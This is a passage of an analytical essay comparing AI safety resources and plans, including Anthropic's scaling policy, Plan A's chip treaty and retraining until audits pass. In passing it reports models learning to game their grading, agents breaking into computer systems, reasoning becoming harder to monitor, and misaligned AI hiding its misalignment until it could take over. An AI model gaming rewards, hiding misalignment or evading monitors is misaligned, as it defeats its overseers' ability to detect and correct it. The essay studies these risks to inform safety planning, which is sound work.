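| Survival and Flourishing Fund, grants for AI | about $29 million | 2025 | outside tally of 89 recipients; 86 per cent of a $34 million total |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60 million | 2025 | a staff member's figure |
| Longview Philanthropy | about $177 million | first half of 2026 | rise in the total on its website |
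| Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million | 2026 | stated plan |
| Anthropic's deals for computing power | $500 billion | known by October 2026 | a critic's list |

The last figure comes from Nathan Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied that such deals were ordinary business. The deals probably run for many years, so their total isn't directly comparable with a year's grants. If they last ten years and philanthropy for AI safety reaches $500 million a year, Anthropic alone would spend 100 times as much on computing power as all the donors spend on safety. Some of that computing power will go to safety research, but Calvin's list doesn't include a breakdown. The philanthropic figures also exclude government and company spending on safety.

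Staffing is just as lopsided. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a machine-learning classifier to identify about 1.6 million American job postings for AI development between January 2010 and February 2026. This is a sixteen-year total of advertisements rather than a count of people employed, and it includes jobs adapting and deploying existing systems. Even so, 600 technical safety staff worldwide is a very small number by comparison.

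None of this shows how large the gap is. A car's brakes cost far less than its engine, but that doesn't mean the car needs more brakes. People in the field sometimes compare their numbers with Britain's 690,900 full-time green jobs in 2023, but checking a neural network may take far fewer workers than insulating houses. In the ports example, 24 ships are too few only because the requirement is 40. There is a rough figure for the resources AI safety has, but none for the resources it needs.

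There are also signs that money is becoming the easiest means to obtain. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, starts from an estimate that philanthropists could soon spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year on all causes, and asks how much AI safety would receive and how much it could use well. One per cent of the lower figure would give AI safety $370 million, or about $336,000 for each of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count, and 10 per cent would give it over $3 million each.

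AI safety has plenty of beginners. The fellowships expect about twice as many graduates in 2026 as the whole field had staff in 2025, and some accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Many fellowships still take fewer people than they have room for. Experienced researchers who can tell newcomers what is worth doing may be scarcer.

### Political support and time

Political support is also a means, and the main one for anyone who wants a slowdown. Americans overwhelmingly say AI should have safety guardrails, but the Yale Youth Poll of spring 2026 found that voters ranked AI near the bottom of a list of 30 issues. Concern may have risen since the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into real computer systems. The employees' letter is better evidence of support, because its signers include senior scientists who would have to slow their own work.

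Advocates of a worldwide agreement on AI safety want the US government's help, but it has so far declined. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Three days later, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported that the president had turned down such cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. A worldwide agreement without the US government would leave out most of the leading developers.

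Time may be scarcer than money. In November 2026 Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. "High" is as vague as the phrases Sherman Kent's colleagues disagreed about. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts his overall probability of a takeover at around 20 to 30 per cent, so he probably didn't mean that one was more likely than not. But if he is right about the timing, many students who begin a doctorate in AI safety now will finish it too late to help prevent a takeover.

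He also expects delay to add only months or years, rather than decades, and thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger.

Some teams have already changed what they work on because of the schedule. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, used to aim to understand them fully. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

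### Whether more effort would be enough

Money can narrow a menu gap, a mismatch between ways and means in which known AI safety methods would work but the field lacks the people to apply them properly. Money alone can't close a design gap, a mismatch between ends and ways in which the methods would fail however well people applied them.

The best recent evidence about current methods comes from a review of one company. In August 2026 Anthropic published an argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of its safeguards or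 alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The models may be safe because they lack certain capabilities, but that wouldn't show that the safeguards work. The structure of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives some support to the view that the company's case for safety relies on such limits. The report's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If a model did have severe, undetected misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere, Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues is itself limited, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed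 nothing.

Lindsey likewise writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so a method that works only in situations like those in training will fail in unfamiliar ones, where a takeover attempt is most likely to arise.

Christiano puts a number on the design gap. He gives a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Most current research, he argues, tries to do one of the following:

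- shape how a model generalises from its training;
- stop a misaligned model from doing harm;
- detect misalignment.

Methods of the same kind tend to fail together. If very capable models learn to seek reward no matter how developers train them, every attempt to shape generalisation fails at once. Monitoring stops working when people can't recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out. Developers may then detect a problem that they can't fix with these methods, in his words, "no matter how much more effort we throw at them". His own centre is looking for a different approach, based on explaining the mechanisms behind a network's behaviour, and he gives it about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

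That leaves a 70 to 80 per cent chance that existing methods could work in principle. Christiano does not find this very reassuring, because a takeover could still happen if developers applied them badly. He thinks developers could push the methods much harder than they do. In these cases the field has a menu gap, and more staff, computing power and time would help.

A hypothetical calculation shows how the two gaps might compare. Suppose the methods have a 25 per cent chance of breaking down and half of those cases end in takeover, contributing 12.5 percentage points of risk. If the total risk is 25 per cent, the other 12.5 points come from cases where the methods could have worked but developers fell short, so perfect execution would remove only half the risk. Christiano gives no such split, and different assumptions would change the proportions.

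A commenter under his essay thinks he is too generous and that most of what companies call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for behaviour that graders like. The commenter adds that the recent cybersecurity incidents happened at roughly similar rates in all companies' models, even though some companies had invested much more in alignment than others. If so, this seriously weakens the view that more investment would close the gap. But the models also differ in their abilities and in how people test them, and the comment includes no figures.

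On this evidence, which gap is largest depends on the end. If the end is to make today's models more honest, the largest gap is probably between ways and means, since known techniques help and developers could apply them more thoroughly. A worldwide slowdown also lacks means, above all political support, although the employees' letter implies that some of the tools for it don't exist yet. If the end is to keep superhuman AI under control, the gap between ends and ways looks the most serious, because nobody can say how many resources would be enough.

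### The case for optimism

Some researchers think the current evidence is better than this suggests. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current models "pretty well aligned". He said he would probably choose the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an older model, over those of a typical person. He remained very worried about future models, so his optimism about current ones is little evidence that superhuman systems will be aligned.

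Other optimists argue that alarm has been one-sided. In 2023, many people took the strange behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, as a sign of trouble ahead. These optimists say that those people should also count the long run of fairly well-behaved assistants since then. They also argue that training would have to push a model very hard to make it deceptive while evading both tests of its internal workings and other AI systems that read its reasoning.

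The incidents of 2026 weaken the first part of this argument, and Lindsey's article weakens the second. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Checks that read a model's written thoughts will catch less as models write out less of their reasoning, so Lindsey's team is working on tools that inspect a network directly.

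Experiments on training offer firmer support for optimism. *Teaching Claude Why*, a May 2026 study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, tested how far safety training carries over to new situations. Researchers trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on cases that resembled the test also improved the score, but it did not improve results on separate audits. Poor generalisation is therefore partly due to the training method, and a better method may exist. The experiment doesn't show that the improvement would hold in a model able to recognise the audit.

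AI systems might also supply the labour that the field lacks. A thousand copies of a good research model would nearly match the field's whole human workforce in 2025. But Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* warns that, on work that is hard to check, models are improving faster at making their output look good than at making it good. Having a second copy review the work helps only partly. Christiano likewise expects AI to remain weak for some time at conceptual research, which is the kind of work needed to close a design gap.

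### Why the requirement moves

If today's models are safe largely because of what they can't do, every gain in ability requires more of safeguards. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that abilities useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The need for safeguards is therefore growing while becoming harder to estimate.

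Models that help build their successors could make it rise faster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports METR's study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Outsiders can't fully check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

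The number of technical safety staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, or grew about 26 per cent a year. If the work required grows faster than that and each person's output stays the same, the field will fall further behind. Better tools could raise each person's output, but the people building more capable models can use the same tools.

Competition among developers also changes the requirement. In the contest between the navy and the raiders, r was the increase in the number of ships the navy needed for each ship it added. If a company spends time on safety and its rivals use that time to overtake it, r is positive, because the most capable models then belong to developers who took less care. Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", depends on the opposite effect. A company at the frontier shows that responsible development is possible and raises the standard for everyone, which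 would make r negative. The navy had 24 ships and needed 36. With r at −0.5, adding 8 ships would be enough, because the navy would have 32 and the requirement would fall by 4, to 32.

There is some evidence for each. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some training to improve safety. Both were responding to incidents, though, so neither was necessarily following the other. Amodei lists costly steps that Anthropic has taken, including strict filters against biological weapons and a delay to one of its models. But the company's latest safety policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. A company would need less of that flexibility if it expected its rivals to slow down with it.

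## Which remedies AI safety plans choose

Nobody seems to have counted AI safety plans by the remedy they choose. The broadest survey, by BlueDot (2025), an organisation that runs AI safety courses, covers more than 50 plans and draws on interviews with more than ten researchers. It sorts the plans by their route to success, such as an international agreement or a careful company that stays ahead of its rivals. Of two other comparisons, *AI governance needs a theory of victory* describes three possible endgames without choosing between them, and *Analysis of global AI governance strategies* considers how three major plans would fare if AI advanced faster or alignment proved harder. The seven plans compared here are well-known examples, not a representative sample, so they illustrate how each remedy works but not how common it is.

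One can classify a plan by comparing it with the version it replaced, or with an approach its authors rejected. The remedy depends on which of ends, ways and means changed, and on the stated reason, because the same action can belong to different remedies. A company that postpones a model to finish its security work is adding time, which is a means. If the company postpones the model because it now thinks nobody should build it, it has changed its end. Whether something is an end or a way also depends on the level of the plan. A worldwide halt is an end for a group campaigning for one, but a way for someone whose end is human survival.

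### Smaller promises

Anthropic scaled back an end when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. The first version, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, for instance in biology, the company had to have stricter safeguards. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund describe this as a commitment to pause development if the safeguards were not ready.

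The third version, of 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has two columns for each level of ability, one for what Anthropic plans to do and one for what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. For AI that could automate AI research, the industry column calls for a strong argument that even the most powerful governments could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's column lists research projects on that kind of security, detailed logs of its AI development, alignment assessments and public reports on risk. The difference between the columns, which Anthropic publishes, is a gap in Lykke's sense.

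Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision: tests could not clearly establish whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without something like a pause, perhaps for years, and he thought some rivals would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity.

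Karnofsky also argues that the old promise distorted the company's judgement. A finding that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced a very damaging pause, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. A naval staff that can't get more ships is similarly tempted to lower its estimate of how many each port needs. The revision removes the penalty for an honest finding, but a company with a model to sell will still prefer a reassuring one.

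The policy allows for rivals explicitly:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor is close | delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

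None of these commitments covers a close race against careless rivals, where the drawbacks of pausing are greatest and the danger may be too. In that case Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing. It would also have to describe in its risk reports how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to alert the public. Anthropic has accepted this gap more deliberately than Congress and the Pentagon accepted theirs, since its acceptance is signed and published. But it has set no limit for a close race comparable to that of the navy's minister, who had decided how many raids would trigger a review and what would happen next.

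The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the loss of firm limits, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments". Karnofsky replies that people work harder for a goal they can reach, as a runner does better by chasing a personal record than a world record. There is some early evidence for this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company had launched its promised security research projects by April, and that in October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, nearly three months ahead of schedule. The first goal only required the company to start the projects. Meeting both suggests that Anthropic has matched its promises to its means, but the gap between its own column and the industry's remains, and the company looks to governments to close it.

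BlueDot's list also includes plans that lower the aim further. These are based on accepting that powerful AI is coming and concentrate on "not dying when it arrives", for example by strengthening infrastructure and institutions. Better defences would limit the damage from many kinds of misuse even if every attempt at coordination failed. They are less promising against a takeover by a superhuman system, because they may be worth very little if the system can get past them.

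### Staff and time from the teams that build models

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic added means, in the form of more time and staff for safety and security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

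Anthropic's transfer of staff should both add means and slow the growth of the requirement, because it takes people from work that makes its models more capable, and more capable models need better safeguards. A navy that moves ships, by contrast, usually opens a gap where they came from. A hundred people is also a large number compared with the 600 technical safety staff in the 2025 count, though some of the hundred will work on security, which that count may not include, and newcomers to alignment will need time to become useful.

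Amodei called the delay proactive, which gives some support to Karnofsky's view that a company can slow down without a binding promise. But six weeks is a short delay, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, so the decision doesn't show what the company would do if caution were expensive.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes legislation, including a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. Amodei considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely.

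Amodei's broader way is the "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in the practice. This is the kind of causal claim Hoffman asks for, and one could check it by watching whether rivals adopt the practices. But Amodei admits that a company at the front also accelerates the field. Anthropic's example may reduce the work other developers still need to do, while its pace gives everyone less time to do it, and he doesn't estimate which effect is larger.

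Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own standard is "still woefully inadequate", so encouraging others to reach it does not make up for a faster race to superintelligence. The disagreement is about which gap matters, since copying a careful company helps to close a menu gap but would leave a design gap unchanged.

### Halts by treaty

Other plans would keep a dangerous system from being built instead of making it safe. *A Narrow Path*, a plan on BlueDot's list by Andrea Miotti and others, would pause the development of superintelligent AI worldwide for 20 years, with an international commission, a joint research body and a tribunal to enforce the pause. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compare four scenarios and prefer one they call "Off Switch and Halt", according to *We need breadth first AI safety plans*. The off switch is the ability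 to restrict dangerous AI development, and the halt is a decision to use it.

Both plans change the way. The technical requirement falls sharply during the halt, because nobody has to align a superintelligence that nobody has built. But the plans need that much more political support, and campaigners have far too little of it at present. The shortfall therefore becomes political instead of technical. That could still be an improvement, because people know how to negotiate and enforce treaties, but nobody yet knows how to align a superhuman system.

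*We need breadth first AI safety plans* gives a reason for Barnett and Scher's preference for "Off Switch and Halt", which is that it depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways to succeed. Other things being equal, fewer conditions do make a plan more robust, but how likely each condition is matters more. A plan that needs four independent conditions, each 80 per cent likely, works 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴), while a plan that needs only two, each 30 per cent likely, works 9 per cent of the time. The argument for a halt therefore depends on how likely a sufficiently broad agreement is.

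Separating the switch from the halt would let governments start tracking chips and training inspectors before they agreed on whether to stop anything. They could also use the same tools for a shorter or narrower pause.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks one country could start to slow AI down by itself. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. He proposes that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. If he is right, the leading country can begin without a treaty, though it would still need one before its rivals learned to advance alone.

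### Plan A

Kokotajlo and five co-authors published their own proposal in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". The authors change the way, from a race to a joint slowdown, in order to gain a means, time. Its main steps are:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or manufacture.
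2. They trace the existing chips, most of which are in enormous data centres.
3. They move almost all of these chips to sites that both countries can audit.
4. They raise a shared ceiling on AI abilities together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.
5. They use those AI systems to work out how to align a superintelligence.

Plan A allows for opponents more thoroughly than most plans do. It assumes that each side will cheat as much as it can, according to *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario. The scenario estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The deal therefore doesn't depend on trust, but it does have a time limit, which would shorten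 if a discovery let developers train dangerous systems on far fewer chips.

The deal might also collapse. Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, while the START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for decades. If an agreement had a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty. This risk is a reason to use the time quickly, and it is a problem for proposals for a 20-year pause.

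As a precaution, Kokotajlo proposes that if the deal breaks down, the parties should destroy any data centres built since it was made. Otherwise the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. This is a reversible step in principle, like the navy's plan to keep up the docks at a port it has left, but a government that had just lost the protection of the deal would have a strong reason to keep its new data centres.

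The plan's assumptions about American politics are much less cautious. Alexander admits that in the plan the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries behave realistically. One reader of the project's announcement objects that it assumes politicians will adopt the AI safety community's worldview by 2028, and leaves out the possibility that Washington simply takes over the AI companies. *Foundational beliefs* (2026) similarly complains that many AI safety strategies depend on "some idealized government" and not the one in office. The present government has taken steps to set up an incident reporting hotline with China, which Amodei applauds, but Plan A would need far more.

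Alexander's defence comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who held that real political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. In Lykke's terms, this is a force-developmental strategy, in which planners use today's shortage of means to decide what to acquire. The equipment for monitoring data centres would take a year or two to develop and would be fairly cheap, adding perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new centre. But Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If so, the strategy becomes an operational one in about two years, and a shortage of political support would then be what Lykke called disastrous.

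### Retraining until the audits pass

A proposal on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog changes the way at a much lower level. Developers audit a model repeatedly while they train it. If they find signs of misalignment, they look quickly for the cause, then retrain from an earlier stage using what they have learned. They stop when the model appears well aligned. If they keep failing in consistent ways, they change plans and try to explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable.

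Few of the other plans include an instruction like the last one. It treats the belief that alignment is achievable as an assumption that could prove false, and makes repeated failure the evidence against it. The weak point is the word "appears". Suppose the audits miss one misaligned model in ten and never reject a good one, and that each attempt is independent:

| Training runs that produce a misaligned model | Runs that pass the audits | Passing models that are misaligned |
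|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 9% |
| 90% | 19% | 47% |
| 99% | 11% | 91% |

The same audits are reassuring when alignment is easy but almost worthless when it is hard. If a company needs many attempts before a model passes, it is probably in one of the lower rows of the table and should trust the result less. Developers who learn from each failure can do better than the table implies, provided they learn how to fix the model and not just how to get one through the audits. A company in a hurry will be tempted to count the first pass as a success, however many failures came before it.

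### AI as extra labour

Several plans would use AI to supply the researchers the field lacks. BlueDot's main example of the "AI does our homework" approach is *The Checklist*, by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, in which a company first aligns a system of roughly human ability and then uses it to align superintelligence. An older OpenAI plan also leads up to automated alignment research. Plan A relies on the same remedy once its treaty has provided the time. Kokotajlo thinks that even a decade of purely human research probably wouldn't be enough, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might plausibly finish in a few years.

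Automation adds means most clearly where people can measure whether it worked. For example, Anthropic could compare the weaknesses found by the system it finished in October with those that people had reported for rewards. Kokotajlo worries most about failures that people cannot measure this way, because a capable misaligned system might realise that it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer needed to.

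When no score is available, somebody has to judge which research is worth doing, and poor judgement matters more as the number of ideas grows. Suppose AI agents write 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are good, and a judge is equally accurate at sorting the good and the bad.

| Judge's accuracy | Good proposals kept | Bad proposals kept | Share of kept proposals that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 360 | 14% |
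| 80% | 80 | 180 | 31% |

With the weaker judge, experienced researchers would have to read 420 proposals to find 60 good ones. Automation would then ease a shortage of labor but worsen the shortage of people who know what is worth doing, who may already be scarcer.

This remedy also has a danger because the new means, unlike ships, might work against the end. The Sons of Iraq posed a similar danger, because many of them had recently been insurgents, but American officers could at least see whether attacks were falling. Alexander calls the difficulty a "bootstraps problem". He answers that the first AI researchers may be only slightly misaligned, and that people could use whatever honest help they get to make the next ones more trustworthy. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of its authors concedes that it may be very difficult to make AI systems competent enough to take over the hardest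 questions, and wishes the team had thought about this more carefully.

### The seven plans compared

| Plan | Remedy | Main reason | What happens to the gap | Allowance for rivals and errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | scales back the end | one company can't make the whole industry safe | accepted openly, and partly passed to governments | commitments depend on rivals; none for a close race with careless ones |
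| Anthropic's delay | adds means | security and alignment need more time and staff | narrows, if known methods work | review in January; relies on rivals to follow |
| *A Narrow Path* | changes the way | nobody should build superintelligence yet | moves to politics | international enforcement |
| "Off Switch and Halt" | changes the way | it depends on the fewest conditions | moves to politics | the switch is useful without a full halt |
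| Plan A | changes the way to gain time | alignment will probably take years | moves to politics | expects cheating and collapse; trusts Washington |
| Retraining until audits pass | changes the way | developers can learn from each failure | narrows, if the audits work | change plans after repeated failure |
| *The Checklist* | adds means | AI can do research that people can't finish | narrows for measurable problems | depends on trustworthy AI researchers |

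Only Anthropic's policy scales back an end, by reducing what the company itself promises. The other plans still aim to prevent catastrophe and look for a better way or more means, as one would expect when the end is a threshold. Three of the seven turn the gap into a political problem, and politics is usually where the people who wrote the plans have the least influence.

### Ambitious ends at long odds

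Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that something like Plan A will happen at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. These figures imply a chance of about 4 per cent (0.05 × 0.85) to 17 per cent (0.20 × 0.85) that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe. Few authors state their plan's chances so openly. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) recorded that Anthropic had presented no alignment or control strategy with an estimate of its chance of success.

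Kokotajlo compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but argues that every alternative is worse. He thinks that without it, AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people. If the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent without the plan and 15 per cent with it, raising the chance of adoption by one percentage point cuts the risk by 0.35 points. That is close to the 0.4 points in Christiano's example of what his research centre might achieve. Campaigning for a plan that will probably never be adopted can therefore be as good a use of effort as working on one that will.

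Karnofsky looks for the largest reduction in risk at an acceptable cost to the business, because he doesn't believe that the world must either adopt dramatically better safety measures or face almost certain disaster. His approach makes most sense if the outlook is already fairly good. Suppose modest improvements double the odds of survival. The chance of survival then rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the odds were even, but only from 1 to about 2 per cent if they were 1 to 99. People who think present methods are almost hopeless can therefore expect little from modest improvements and have good reason to hold out for a halt, while those who think the odds are roughly even can defend Anthropic's smaller goals.

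Pursuing a long shot does most harm when it uses up means that a more likely future would need. BlueDot thinks this conflict is often mild because the work needs different people: political experts for treaties, technical researchers for alignment and entrepreneurs for resilience. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* recommends covering several futures before working out one in detail. Plan A's team has started to do this. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, two of its members have written guidance for a responsible company in a "Plan C" world, where developers have much less time. The team estimates at least an 80 per cent chance that the world will need something other than Plan A, but the Plan C guidance is still described as "a very rough draft".
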